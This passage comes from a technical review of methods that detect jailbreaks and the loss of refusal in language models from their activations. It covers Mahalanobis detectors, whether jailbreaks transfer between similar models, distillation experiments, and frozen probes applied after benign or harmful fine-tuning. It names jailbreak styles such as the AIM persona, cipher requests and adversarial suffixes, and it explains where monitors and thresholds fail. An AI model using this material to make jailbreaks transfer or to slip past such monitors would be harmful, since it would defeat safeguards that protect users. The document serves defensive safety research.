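| LLaVA, nearest neighbor | 0.961, 85.3% | 0.953, 86.9% | 0.977, 92.0% |
| InternVL, Mahalanobis | 0.810, 50.6% | 0.832, 55.8% | 0.950, 88.7% |
| InternVL, nearest neighbor | 0.846, 76.4% | 0.873, 84.6% | 0.930, 87.7% |

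Without a projection, Mahalanobis distance on InternVL had an accuracy near chance but an AUROC of 0.81. It ranked most pairs of prompts correctly, but the threshold was so badly placed that the detector flagged nearly every prompt. Hua and colleagues had set the threshold on prompts from the training datasets, and distances in the full space probably shifted with the source of the prompts. Much of the projection's improvement on this model came from fixing this threshold problem.

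The choice of tokens mattered more than the projection. When Hua and colleagues averaged activations over all tokens in LLaVA instead of using the last token's, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC fell from 0.986 to 0.738.

### What the learned projection repairs

Projecting from 4,096 to 256 dimensions helps partly because it cuts the number of separate covariance entries to estimate from about 8.4 million to 32,896. But some training datasets had fewer than 256 prompts, so their covariance matrices would have no inverse even after projection.

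Hua and colleagues therefore also used Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which pulls the variance in every direction toward the average:

$$\hat\Sigma=(1-\lambda)\,\Sigma+\lambda\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{d}\,I.$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions, $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/d$ is the average variance, and the method estimates $\lambda$ from the data. In a cluster like the one in *SCARCE*, with a variance of 1/60 in each of eight dimensions and almost none in the other 56, the fixed floor of 0.00001 makes squared movements in the 56 count nearly 1,700 times as much as those in the eight. Shrinkage with $\lambda=0.1$ would reduce this to about 73 times.

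PCA to 256 dimensions barely helped Mahalanobis distance on InternVL, so reducing dimensions is not enough by itself. PCA keeps whatever varies most, which in a model that reads images and text may be the format or topic of the prompt. The learned projection uses labels to keep what separates benign from malicious prompts. Both parts of its training contributed in a separate test on LLaVA, where the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC fell from 0.988 to 0.906 without the term that separates the benign and malicious centers, and to 0.924 without the terms that group prompts by dataset.

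A single PCA direction was probably enough in *SCARCE* because the activations came from a judge model. Llama Guard is trained to tell safe from unsafe text, so that distinction may well be the largest source of variation in its last layer. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) also describes a safe–unsafe axis in a PCA plot of another judge model's activations. In that paper, adding a Mahalanobis detector helped most on datasets far from the axis, which a projection onto it would describe worst.

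Subtracting the two distances makes a further repair, because it restores a direction. If the benign and malicious clusters shared one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the squared terms in $z$ would cancel:

$$D_M^2(z,\mu_b)-D_M^2(z,\mu_m)=2(\mu_m-\mu_b)^\top\Sigma^{-1}z+\text{constant}.$$

The result is a projection along the Fisher direction, so a prompt on the far side of the malicious center would score as more malicious. Hua and colleagues fit separate covariances and don't square the distances, so the terms in their detector only partly cancel.

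### Success without a projection

Mahalanobis distance on raw activations can separate benign from malicious prompts when the test is easy. Using only 414 benign training prompts and no learned projection, Hua and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.994 on an earlier benchmark, but its benign and malicious datasets form clearly separate groups even on a two-dimensional plot. A detector trained only on benign data can mistake unfamiliar harmless inputs for harmful ones. Hua and colleagues showed this with JailDAM, which also learns only from benign prompts but uses reconstruction error instead of a distance. Its AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.71 when they added unfamiliar harmless data, including questions about medical images.

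*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur et al., 2026) tested Mahalanobis distance from safe data on six models with a wider range of data. The distance had an AUROC between 0.756 and 0.914, compared with 0.972 to 0.993 for a linear probe trained on both safe and unsafe examples. The distance is informative without a projection, but training with labels improves detection considerably.

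Dimensions with little variance can also carry useful signal. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how the last token's activation changes from one layer to the next. It reports that the clearest signs of misbehavior, including behavior set off by hidden triggers planted in training, appear in the dimensions where ordinary prompts vary least. Dividing by the standard deviation helps in that case. Whether it helps or hurts with jailbreaks depends on whether they move activations along those dimensions more than ordinary prompts do, and the covariance of the reference data alone isn't enough to determine that.

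### Malicious inputs and harmful answers

Hua and colleagues' detectors use the attacked model's own activations, but their labels describe the input rather than the model's answer. While analyzing a competing detector, they found that Qwen2.5-VL refused most prompts from one image attack in the test set. A detector with a perfect score on this benchmark would flag those prompts along with the ones the model answered, so it could not track compliance.

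The reference clusters limit these detectors too. On attacks that spread a harmful request over several harmless-looking turns, accuracy was as low as 11.2 percent when the training data included no such attack. Adding five to ten examples to the training data raised it sharply.

*TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring a change in the attacked model's state because it tracks activations while the model writes. It fits one cluster to benign instructions and one to malicious instructions, adds a constant to the variances, and subtracts the Mahalanobis distance to the malicious cluster from the distance to the benign one. At the end of a jailbreak prompt, the activations often overlap with the benign region, but they drift toward the malicious one as the model writes its harmful answer. On average, the drift began almost at once in Vicuna-7B and after more than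 37 tokens in Llama-2-7B.

The comparison covered only jailbreaks that produced harmful answers and ordinary benign responses, so it doesn't show whether activations drift less when a jailbreak fails. Activations also depend on the text already written, so harmful text might shift them the same way even if another model had written it. The distance alone was not specific enough to stop answers safely. Liu and colleagues have a language model check each alarm, and removing that check raised the added false positives on harmless requests from 1.0 to 18.4 percentage points.

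## Similarity between whole models and the transfer of jailbreaks

Similarity scores such as CKA, Procrustes distance and nearest-neighbor overlap compare how two models arrange the same prompts in activation space. Researchers long chose among these scores by which transformations each one ignores, and the scores often disagreed about the same networks. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, instead judged the scores against network behavior. They argued that a score should change when a change in the activations affects what a network can do, and should barely change otherwise.

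### Similarity scores against accuracy

Ding and colleagues focused on CKA, Procrustes distance and projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA). PWCCA finds pairs of directions, one in each network, along which the activations correlate most strongly, then takes a weighted average of the correlations.

One test used copies of BERT, an early language model, trained from different random seeds. The copies behave alike, so the same layer should look similar in each. But PWCCA placed layer 7 of one copy further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer of the first copy. CKA performed best on this test.

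CKA did worst when the team deleted principal components (directions of variation) from BERT's last layer, starting with those of least variance. After each deletion, they fitted a simple classifier to the remaining activations to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They counted a change as detectable once the distance from the original layer exceeded the distance between two copies of the model with different seeds. CKA didn't cross that threshold until 97 percent of the components were gone and accuracy had fallen from 80 to 63 percent (guessing gives 50). Procrustes distance crossed it with about 85 percent of the components gone and accuracy at 70 percent, and PWCCA with about 55 percent gone and accuracy at 75 percent.

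CKA missed these losses because, as explained earlier, it weights each direction by the square of its variance. The Procrustes distance depends on an overlap $P$ that uses the variances themselves. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along component $i$ and $K$ is the set of components that remain, then

$$P=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\in K}\lambda_i}{\sum_i\lambda_i}}.$$

CKA follows the same formula with $\lambda_i^2$ in place of $\lambda_i$. For centered activations scaled to the same size, the squared Procrustes distance is $2-2P$. Suppose one component has a variance of 100 and a hundred others have a variance of 1 each. Deleting the hundred small components removes half the total variance and any behavior that depends on them. This lowers $P$ to 0.71 but CKA only to 0.995.

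Ding and colleagues then took the most accurate network in each collection as a reference and tested whether networks at a greater distance from it also differed more from it in accuracy. The table gives the Spearman correlations.

| What varied | Accuracy measured on | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Matching questions to answers | 0.876 | 0.862 | 0.763 |
| Seed and deleted components | Film reviews | 0.751 | 0.860 | 0.870 |
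| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.462 | 0.551 | 0.568 |
| Both training seeds | Antonyms | 0.227 | 0.243 | 0.204 |
| Both training seeds | Numerical reasoning | 0.122 | 0.071 | 0.031 |

The last three rows are the most relevant to safety, because in them the team measured activations on ordinary data and accuracy on unusual data. On the misleading sentence pairs, 100 models that did about equally well on ordinary data had accuracies from 0 to nearly 60 percent, and all three distances predicted part of the difference. On antonyms and numerical reasoning, the distances predicted little or nothing. A distance computed on ordinary inputs can therefore predict behavior on unusual ones, but not reliably.

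### From three scores to 24

Later work makes it hard to recommend any single measure. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 similarity measures on six tests, using language, image and graph networks. Over all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and 11th for graphs. CKA is insensitive to small components, which evidently matters only in some comparisons.

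Two of the six tests compare similarity with behavior. One uses the difference in accuracy between two models, and the other uses differences in their outputs on individual inputs. These two measures can give very different results. If two models each misclassify a different 10 percent of film reviews, they have the same accuracy but disagree on 20 percent of the reviews. Likewise, two chat models can have the same attack success rate even if entirely different jailbreaks work on them.

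ReSi compared ten BERT models fine-tuned on film reviews with different seeds. CKA had a correlation of −0.06 with differences in accuracy and 0.48 with the divergence between output probabilities. The corresponding correlations were 0.17 and 0.54 for nearest-neighbor overlap, and −0.14 and 0.40 for Procrustes distance. These figures are uncertain because the 45 pairs come from only ten models. Still, the measures tracked differences in individual outputs better than differences in overall accuracy, and jailbreak transfer is a matter of individual outputs.

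Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, worked out when similar activations should imply similar abilities. They score how well an allowed type of map $\psi$, such as a rotation, can reconstruct one set of activations $Z_2$ from another, $Z_1$:

$$S(Z_1\to Z_2)=1-\frac{\min_\psi \mathbb{E}\,\|Z_2-\psi(Z_1)\|^2}{\mathrm{Var}(Z_2)}.$$

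The similarity score is the lower of the values computed in the two directions. Allowing more maps never lowers the score and can raise it, so two networks can look different under rotations but nearly identical under general linear maps. In simple networks, CKA closely followed the version of the score that allows rotation and uniform scaling ($R^2=0.937$).

Under certain conditions, perfect reconstruction in both directions guarantees that the two sets of activations support every task equally well. Equal performance on a task doesn't guarantee perfect reconstruction, because the two networks can discard different details that are irrelevant to the task. Almudévar and Ortega's experiments on 58 image classifiers fit both results. As similarity approached 1, one network's activations almost always worked in the other's later layers after being transformed by a fitted linear map, but they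 often worked at low similarity too. The experiments did not include transformers.

This guarantee is weaker for refusal than it sounds. In the three-number model used earlier, the refusal coordinate accounts for only 1/126 of the total variance, so scrambling it would still leave a reconstruction score of 125/126, or about 0.992. Like the results of Harvey and colleagues, the guarantee also applies only when a new readout is fitted, so a model that still represents harm but no longer refuses could count as equivalent to the original.

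### Predicting which jailbreaks transfer

A jailbreak transfers if a prompt that works on one model (the source) also works on another (the target). Transfer lets attackers develop prompts on an open model and use them against a closed one. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* reports the largest test of whether similarity between models predicts transfer.

The researchers used 20 open chat models from 2024 (seven Llama, seven Gemma and six Qwen), with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten answers to each prompt from every model. A judge model scored the answers.

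In a talk on the work, Angell (2026) explained that the team computed similarity without any harmful prompts. They ran about 10,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca through each model and recorded the last token's activation. Because the models have different numbers of layers, they chose layers by relative depth, such as halfway or three quarters of the way through. They then found each instruction's 100 nearest neighbors in each model and measured the overlap between the two sets. Random neighbors would give an overlap of about 0.01. The observed values were far higher, though rarely above 0.5.

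The more similar two models were, the more jailbreaks they tended to share. Angell called the correlation loose, but noted that no highly similar pair had low transfer. The correlation was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which he connected to the idea that larger models converge on similar representations. But only six of the 20 models are that large, and three of those are 70-billion-parameter Llamas. The six models form only 15 pairs, and the three Llama pairs could account for much of the tighter correlation.

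The other factor was the jailbreak's strength on the source model, as scored by the judge. Stronger jailbreaks transferred more often, which would happen even if the source model had no special relation to the target, because some prompts work on almost every model. Persona-style prompts, for example, transferred far more often than requests in cipher. A request in cipher can fail because the model misunderstands it, even if the model doesn't refuse. Given a request for help with malware with the vowels removed, one model explained an ordinary remote-login tool.

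Noise in the scores probably weakens the correlations. For nearly one prompt in five, the scores for the same model's ten answers ranged from the lowest possible to the highest. Angell now considers ten answers per prompt far too few.

A similarity score also gives each pair of models a single value for all prompts, so it can't predict which jailbreaks will transfer. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2026) look for predictors of transfer for individual jailbreaks. They report three statistical properties that correlate strongly with the transfer of meaningless suffixes. They measure at least one of these properties on the prompt before adding the suffix.

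### Making two models more alike

The 20-model study tested whether similarity causes transfer by making models more similar through distillation, which trains one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher). It used three student-teacher pairs, each spanning two model families. The only teacher answers used in training were to benign instructions. Because fine-tuning can destroy refusal, the training data also included 5,120 of the student's own refusals of harmful requests.

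During distillation, similarity rose quickly and leveled off within one pass through the data. With Gemma 2 27B as teacher and Qwen2.5 14B as student, it rose from 0.28 to 0.42. The other pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12, but distillation between two Llama models had almost no effect on their similarity.

After distillation, jailbreaks that worked on the student transferred to the teacher more often at every strength threshold the team tried. The increase was modest for the fixed collection of 33 methods, though it was greater for larger models. The team also used an automated attack to optimize new suffixes against each student before and after distillation. Angell reports that distillation raised the transfer of these suffixes slightly in the smallest pair and by close to half or more in the larger ones.

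The study concludes that greater similarity causes greater transfer. But the result for the fixed prompts needs a closer look, because of how the team computed transfer. If $S$ is the set of prompts whose strength on the student is at least $\tau$, the rate is

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{p\in S}\text{success of } p \text{ on the teacher}.$$

Distillation doesn't change the teacher, so each prompt works as well on the teacher as before. The rate can change only because prompts enter or leave $S$. For example, if 100 persona prompts and 100 persuasion prompts break the student, and 60 of the persuasion prompts but none of the persona prompts break the teacher, transfer is 60/200, or 30 percent. If distillation then makes the student resist the persona prompts, transfer doubles to 60/100, even though the same 60 prompts break the teacher.

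AIM is a prompt that asks the model to play an amoral chatbot. The jailbreak's strength on Qwen2.5 7B was almost 0.9 before distillation from Llama 3.1 8B, which usually resists it, and dropped sharply during training. This made the student a better indicator of the teacher's weaknesses, as the similarity hypothesis predicts. But the added refusals could have weakened AIM regardless of the teacher. A listener at the talk asked whether fine-tuning alone might explain the new robustness, and Angell answered that the evidence could not separate the possibilities.

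The optimized suffixes are better evidence because they are new prompts and can produce new successes against the teacher. But the attack optimized each suffix to elicit a particular harmful answer, which the distilled student generated after its refusal direction was removed. That answer may resemble the teacher's own writing, which could make it easier to elicit from the teacher whether or not the two models' activations are similar.

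### Similarity or shared training

Among the original 20 models, similarity is hard to separate from ancestry. Of the 190 pairs, 57 are within a family, and these pairs are more similar. Angell pointed out that models in the same family may share training data or descend from one another. Shared data could produce both similar activations and shared weaknesses, and Angell acknowledged that similarity might be a proxy for the real cause. Correlating similarity with transfer only among the 133 pairs from different families would remove the most obvious confounder.

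Each student and teacher in the distillation experiment came from different families, so transfer can rise without common ancestry. But the experiment doesn't establish that greater similarity caused the rise, because training on a teacher's answers changes the student's style, habits and activations together, and any of these could affect which jailbreaks work. The rise in transfer also didn't closely follow the rise in similarity during training. The researchers plausibly attribute this mismatch to measuring similarity at a single layer, but it still weakens the evidence for the causal claim.

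Training two additional students would help test whether similarity to the original teacher causes jailbreaks to transfer. One would train on its own benign answers plus the same refusals, to show the effect of fine-tuning alone. The other would train on answers from an unrelated teacher. If similarity is the cause, jailbreaks found on either student should not transfer much better to the original teacher after training unless that student has also become more similar to the teacher.

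There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that text jailbreaks need similar activations. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) includes a proof about two networks that compute the same function through different internal representations. A two-layer linear network illustrates the idea. As in Park and colleagues' argument about inner products, an invertible matrix $A$ and its inverse cancel:

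$$W_2W_1x=(W_2A^{-1})(AW_1)x.$$

Both versions give the same output for every input $x$, so any input that breaks one breaks the other. Yet CKA between their hidden layers can be low if $A$ stretches some directions much more than others. An attack that adds a vector $\delta$ directly to the hidden layer changes the first network's output by $W_2\delta$ and the second's by $W_2A^{-1}\delta$, so it may work on only one of them. This is consistent with the paper's experiments, in which attacks on the internal activations of language models jailbroke those models but didn't transfer.

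*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* studies text prompts, so similarity between models is not strictly necessary for the jailbreaks to transfer. Similarity may matter more for image jailbreaks. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* argues that each model converts images into activations through its own components, so an image attack acts like an attack on the activations and transfers only between models with similar internal geometry.

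The evidence suggests that similarity between models roughly predicts jailbreak transfer, but it does not yet show that similarity causes transfer. Shared training, through common data or distillation, also explains most of these results.

### A loss of refusal that similarity misses

Another listener argued to Angell that a Llama model would have almost the same activations on benign prompts just before and just after refusal training, but very different refusal behavior. Angell agreed that one could construct such counterexamples. He defended benign prompts as the harder test, because a correlation is more impressive when the similarity score uses no harmful requests.

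That is a reasonable argument for using the score to predict transfer, but not for using it to detect a loss of refusal. In the three-number model, harmless requests average 0 on the refusal coordinate and harmful ones average 6. If fine-tuning moved every harmful request to 0 and left the harmless ones unchanged, the average projection of harmful requests on the refusal direction would fall from 6 to 0. But on harmless prompts, nearest-neighbor overlap and CKA would both be exactly 1 and the Procrustes distance would be 0, because the activations for those prompts would not have moved.

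Adding harmful prompts would help only partly. Nearest neighbors depend on the total distance between prompts. In a real model, topic, format and length contribute to that distance along many directions. Two requests about explosives could therefore remain neighbors after both lost their refusal component, and CKA might barely change.

The same score can still predict transfer among the 20 models because they differ in how they process the wrapper around a request, such as whether they can decode a cipher or will adopt a persona. These behaviors depend on many features that also affect ordinary instructions, and a score for the whole representation can reflect them. The models varied much less in whether they had learned to refuse, since all of them had safety training. No highly similar pair in this sample had low transfer, but the sample didn't include the same model before and after refusal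 training.

Similarity is also symmetric, but a loss of refusal makes jailbreak transfer one-sided. Suppose 5 of 100 jailbreak prompts work on an aligned model, and 95, including those 5, work on a copy that has lost most of its refusal. All 5 jailbreaks that work on the aligned model transfer to the copy, but only 5 of the copy's 95 transfer back. No single similarity value can represent both rates. The main comparison of the 20 models used a symmetric measure of transfer, which would also obscure this difference.

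Angell reported that when the team distilled on benign answers alone, the student's safety training broke down completely. Using both benign and harmful prompts to compare that student with the one that also trained on refusals could directly test whether nearest-neighbor overlap reflects the difference in refusal or mostly their shared training.

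## Loss of refusal after benign fine-tuning in 138 models

A fine-tuned model starts as a copy of the aligned model, so researchers can fit a classifier on the aligned model's activations and apply it unchanged to the fine-tuned model. Cao and colleagues did this with 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, then compared the classifier's outputs with how often each version gave harmful help.

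The eight models have 8 to 32 billion parameters and come from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo families. The team fine-tuned each one with LoRA on five harmless datasets: everyday instructions (Alpaca and Dolly), coding instructions (Code-Alpaca), math word problems (GSM8K) and medical exam questions (MedQA). Three random seeds for each combination gave 120 fine-tuned models. The team also retrained every weight of two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on the three instruction datasets, which added 18 more.

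Each model then answered 288 harmful requests. Cao and colleagues count a fine-tune as weakening refusal if harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points, which happened in 84 of the 138. Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 LoRA versions of the seven models that aren't mixture-of-experts (a design that uses only some of a model's weights for each token), with a median rise of 22 points. Training on math or medical questions mostly had little effect on refusal, but math training raised OLMo's compliance by 23 to 35 points. Changing only the seed could change compliance by up to 26 points.

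### One probe at two tokens

At every layer of each aligned model, Cao and colleagues fitted one linear probe at the request's last token and another at the template's last token. Each probe scores a request by a weighted sum of its standardized activations, with weights chosen to tell 432 harmful requests from 432 harmless ones. The team froze the probes, applied them to the fine-tuned models, and calculated how much of the original separation remained:

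$$\text{retention}=\frac{d'_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{d'_{\text{aligned}}}.$$

Retention is 1 if fine-tuning leaves the separation unchanged and 0.5 if it cuts the separation in half. Each model's figure is the median over layers from 50 to 95 percent of its depth.

| | Request's last token | Template's last token |
|---|---|---|
| Median retention where refusal weakened | 1.03 | 0.38 |
| Median retention where refusal held | 1.01 | 0.87 |
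| Harmful requests missed at the original threshold, where refusal weakened | At most 3% | Median 39% |
| Spearman correlation of retention with the rise in compliance | 0.16 | −0.87 |

Whether this measure tracks the loss of refusal depends on which token is used. At the template's last token, the correlation within single models ranged from −0.93 to −0.69. At the request's last token, the probe worked as well as before, even in a Ministral version that complied with 91.7 percent of harmful requests. Averaging over all the request's tokens gave a correlation of −0.38, but retention never fell below 0.90.

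This result doesn't require a trained classifier. The aligned model's refusal direction, a difference of means, retained a median of 43% of its separation in models whose refusal weakened and 88% in models whose refusal held. Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction retained 101% in both groups.

Retention tracks refusal behavior more closely than it tracks the training data. Math training usually left retention high, but in OLMo it weakened refusal and produced the lowest retention of any LoRA run, 0.20 to 0.23. In all four combinations of model and dataset where only some seeds weakened refusal, those seeds had lower retention than the others.

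Retention ranks models less precisely once they have lost much of their refusal. Its correlation with compliance is only about −0.4 among the nine LoRA versions of Llama with weakened refusal, and about 0.1 among Llama's nine full fine-tunes. In Ministral the correlation is still −0.8, but two versions with compliance of 63.5 and 91.7 percent both have a retention of 0.45. These correlations are calculated from the published figures, which give retention to two decimals.

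### How far the activations moved

Cao and colleagues also measured raw displacement, the L2 distance between a request's activation before and after fine-tuning. They divided it by the class gap, the distance between the aligned model's mean activations for harmful and harmless requests at the same layer. At the request's last token, activations moved by a median of 0.54 class gaps where refusal weakened and 0.31 where it held. At the template's last token, they moved by 0.84 even where refusal held.

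The table covers only fine-tunes that weakened refusal.

| Model | Rise in compliance (points) | Movement at request's last token | Movement at template's last token | Retention at template's last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33–58 | 0.56–0.74 | 1.21–1.40 | 0.27–0.34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20–31 | 0.45–0.53 | 1.05–1.16 | 0.44–0.53 |
| Ministral-8B | 22–67 | 0.13–0.17 | 1.10–1.29 | 0.44–0.49 |
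| Gemma-3-12B | 11–16 | 0.90–1.00 | 1.15–1.24 | 0.33–0.37 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 11–47 | 0.70–1.39 | 1.02–1.30 | 0.20–0.45 |
| Qwen3-14B | 12–34 | 0.34–0.46 | 1.14–1.26 | 0.35–0.49 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11–20 | 0.32–0.43 | 1.25–1.57 | 0.57–0.76 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 10–21 | 0.46–0.54 | 0.97–1.13 | 0.41–0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning | 53–84 | 1.02–1.50 | 1.68–1.91 | 0.23–0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, full fine-tuning | 38–68 | 0.72–0.94 | 1.23–1.32 | 0.32–0.41 |

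Across models, displacement at the request's last token is a poor predictor of how much compliance rises. Ministral's activations moved least, yet its compliance rose by up to 67 points, while Gemma's moved about six times as far and its compliance rose by at most 16. Measuring displacement in L2 distance may explain some of this, since the same distance is a smaller relative shift in a model whose classes are far apart. At the template's last token, Qwen3-32B's activations moved furthest of the LoRA models, but it had one of the smallest rises in compliance.

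Displacement might still track compliance within a single model. In both Llama and Qwen3-8B, full fine-tuning moved activations at the template's last token further than LoRA did, and it also raised compliance more. But Cao and colleagues do not report a correlation between displacement and compliance, or ranges for individual models where refusal held.

L2 distance is hard to interpret here because most of the movement can be unrelated to refusal. Suppose a harmful request's activation moves 1.2 class gaps in total, including half a class gap toward the harmless mean. The movement perpendicular to that direction is then $\sqrt{1.2^2-0.5^2}=1.09$ class gaps, and the movement toward the harmless mean contributes only 17 percent of the squared distance.

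### Why AUROC stayed near 1

At the template's last token, the frozen probe's AUROC stayed at or above 0.981 in all 138 models, even where retention fell to 0.20. AUROC depends only on how the probe's scores rank the examples, so two classes that start far apart can move much closer together before AUROC changes much.

Where refusal weakened, the gap between the mean scores fell to a median of 0.53 of its original size, and the pooled spread grew by a factor of 1.30. To see what this does, suppose that harmless scores have a mean of 0, harmful ones have a mean of 8, both have a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 4. If the harmless scores don't move, the same changes in gap and spread give the harmful class a mean of 4.24 and a standard deviation of 1.54. For normally distributed scores,

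$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1-m_0}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_0^2}}\right)=\Phi(2.31)\approx0.99,$$

where $m_1$ and $s_1$ are the harmful class's mean and standard deviation, $m_0$ and $s_0$ are the harmless class's, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The separation $d'$ has fallen from 8 to about 3.3, and 44 percent of harmful requests are now below the old threshold, but the AUROC has barely changed.

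In Cao and colleagues' main test, harmless requests kept their old scores, and none crossed the threshold in any model. There was therefore no shared drop in both classes' scores, which $d'$ would have missed.

### What a refitted probe hides

At the template's last token, probes refitted on each fine-tuned model retained a median of 0.67 of the separation in models where refusal weakened, compared with 0.38 for the frozen probes. In models where refusal held, the refitted probes retained 0.95.

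The difference arises because a refitted probe can change direction. Suppose activations have two coordinates and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. In the aligned model, the harmful mean minus the harmless mean is (6, 0), so $d'$ is 6. After fine-tuning, the difference is (2.3, 3.3). The frozen probe still uses only the first coordinate, so its $d'$ falls to 2.3, or 38 percent of the original. The refitted probe turns toward the new difference, which gives a $d'$ of $\sqrt{2.3^2+3.3^2}=4.0$, or 67 percent.

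A refitted probe therefore measures how much information about harmfulness remains in any linear form. The frozen probe also detects whether that information has moved away from the direction the aligned model used. This makes the frozen probe more useful for detecting lost refusal, because the later layers start with weights suited to the old arrangement. But fine-tuning changes those layers too, so they may no longer use the old direction. A frozen probe with one hidden layer, which can draw a curved boundary, retained 0.51, so the limits of a straight boundary don't explain all of the loss at this token.

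### Which requests get through

To track individual requests, Cao and colleagues rescaled the frozen probe's scores so that the aligned model's mean score is 0 for harmless requests and 1 for harmful ones. The table shows three harmful requests to Llama before and after fine-tuning on Alpaca.

| Request | Request's last token | Template's last token | Answer after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| List tools for scraping email addresses | 0.84 → 0.90 | 0.65 → 0.01 | Complies |
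| Show how to steal personal information for fraud | 1.23 → 1.37 | 0.97 → 0.99 | Refuses with a stock sentence |
| Explain how to grow antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home | 0.81 → 0.85 | 0.97 → 0.30 | Declines with a warning |

The email, fraud and bacteria requests all still score as harmful at the request's last token. At the template's last token, the score falls to the harmless average for the email request, doesn't change for the fraud request, and falls most of the way for the bacteria request, which the model still refuses. The score for the bank-robbery request from the start of the report fell only to 0.52, but the model planned the robbery. No single threshold at this token would separate the refusals from the compliant answers in these four cases.

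The score separates the harmful requests a fine-tuned model complied with from those it refused better than chance. Among models that complied with at least ten harmful requests, the median AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.96, depending on which aligned model had been fine-tuned. Scores from before fine-tuning reached only 0.45 to 0.68 on the same task, so the requests the models complied with were mostly not the ones that had been borderline at the start. Each comparison is within one model, so this result is separate from the ranking of models.

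### When and where the change appears

The loss of separation at the template's last token appears early in training. Cao and colleagues checked one seed of each LoRA run after 25, 50 and 100 of its 200 steps. In runs that ended with weakened refusal, median retention had already fallen to 0.50 after 25 steps, close to its final 0.45, while harmful compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. In seven of the eight models, every run that ended with weakened refusal had lower retention at step 25 than every run that kept it. Measuring retention early might therefore warn of a rise in harmful compliance before it has fully appeared.

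The two groups of fine-tunes began to diverge between 30 and 69 percent of the way through the layers, depending on the model, and retention was lowest in the last third. In five of the eight models, the change was visible by the halfway point, which is too early for it to be just a side effect of choosing the first word.

### Checks on the probe

Fine-tuning trains a model on answers, and the model computes the first word of each answer at the template's last token, so many kinds of information might change there. Cao and colleagues tested this with a frozen probe for whether a request is long or short. The probe's retention at that token fell to 0.72 in fine-tunes where refusal held and to 0.58 in those where it weakened. The change is therefore partly general, but the harmfulness probe fully separated the two groups of fine-tunes in all eight models, while the length probe did so in only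 two.

The probes might also be detecting the style of the datasets. Most of the harmful requests came from AdvBench, and the harmless ones came from Dolly and Alpaca. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that a classifier using only word frequencies separates AdvBench from Alpaca with an AUROC of 0.992. Near-perfect separation on such data is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects harmfulness. Matching harmful and harmless requests by word count left Cao and colleagues' results almost unchanged, but the requests also differ in other ways.

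The probes did worse on requests from other sources, with AUROC falling to between 0.83 and 0.96 even in the aligned models. After fine-tunes that weakened refusal, median retention was 0.84 at the request's last token and 0.46 at the template's last token. Retention was therefore still higher at the request, but the reading there stayed intact only for the original sources. At the original threshold, the probe at the request's last token flagged only 27 to 51 percent of the new harmful requests in the aligned models, so a monitor built on it would need recalibrating.

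The contrast was also smaller on XSTest, which contains safe prompts that sound dangerous, along with unsafe counterparts. Retention at the template's last token was 0.80 where refusal weakened and 0.96 where it held. In Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, retention was slightly higher where refusal weakened. One possible reason for the smaller contrast is that aligned models already place many safe but dangerous-sounding prompts on the refusal side. On a similar set, the probe at the template's last token flagged 47 to 83 percent of harmless prompts. If fine-tuning moves those prompts along with the harmful ones, $d'$ does not reflect the change.

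Retention levels can't be compared across models. Qwen3-32B kept 0.57 to 0.76 of its separation while its compliance rose by 11 to 20 points. Five Gemma versions kept 0.42 to 0.50, although their compliance rose by 8 points or less. A provider could use the measure to rank versions of one model, but not to set one safety limit for all models. Cao and colleagues didn't test whether the change at the template's last token causes the loss of refusal or just accompanies it.

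### Harmful training data

Lee and colleagues applied frozen probes to models after a more direct attack, LoRA training on harmful questions with harmful answers. After training on 100 examples, explicit refusals fell from above 90 percent to at most 6 percent in all six models. The harmful and benign test prompts came from a single dataset, which made them harder to tell apart by style. Word frequencies alone separated them with an AUROC of about 0.84.

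As with benign fine-tuning, the frozen probe still ranked examples mostly correctly after the attack, but its original threshold often stopped working. At the last token before the answer, the probe's AUROC was between 0.750 and 0.995 across 72 combinations of model, layer and seed, and it beat the word-frequency classifier in 67 of them. With the original threshold, accuracy was 60 percent or lower in 49 combinations, where guessing would give 50 percent.

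The probe's accuracy was lower in models where its average score over all prompts had moved further, measured in original standard deviations (Spearman correlation −0.80). This correlation isn't evidence that the movement tracks refusal, because accuracy and movement are calculated from the same scores and nearly every attacked model had stopped refusing. The average also can't distinguish a fall in scores for harmful prompts alone from a fall for both classes of prompt.

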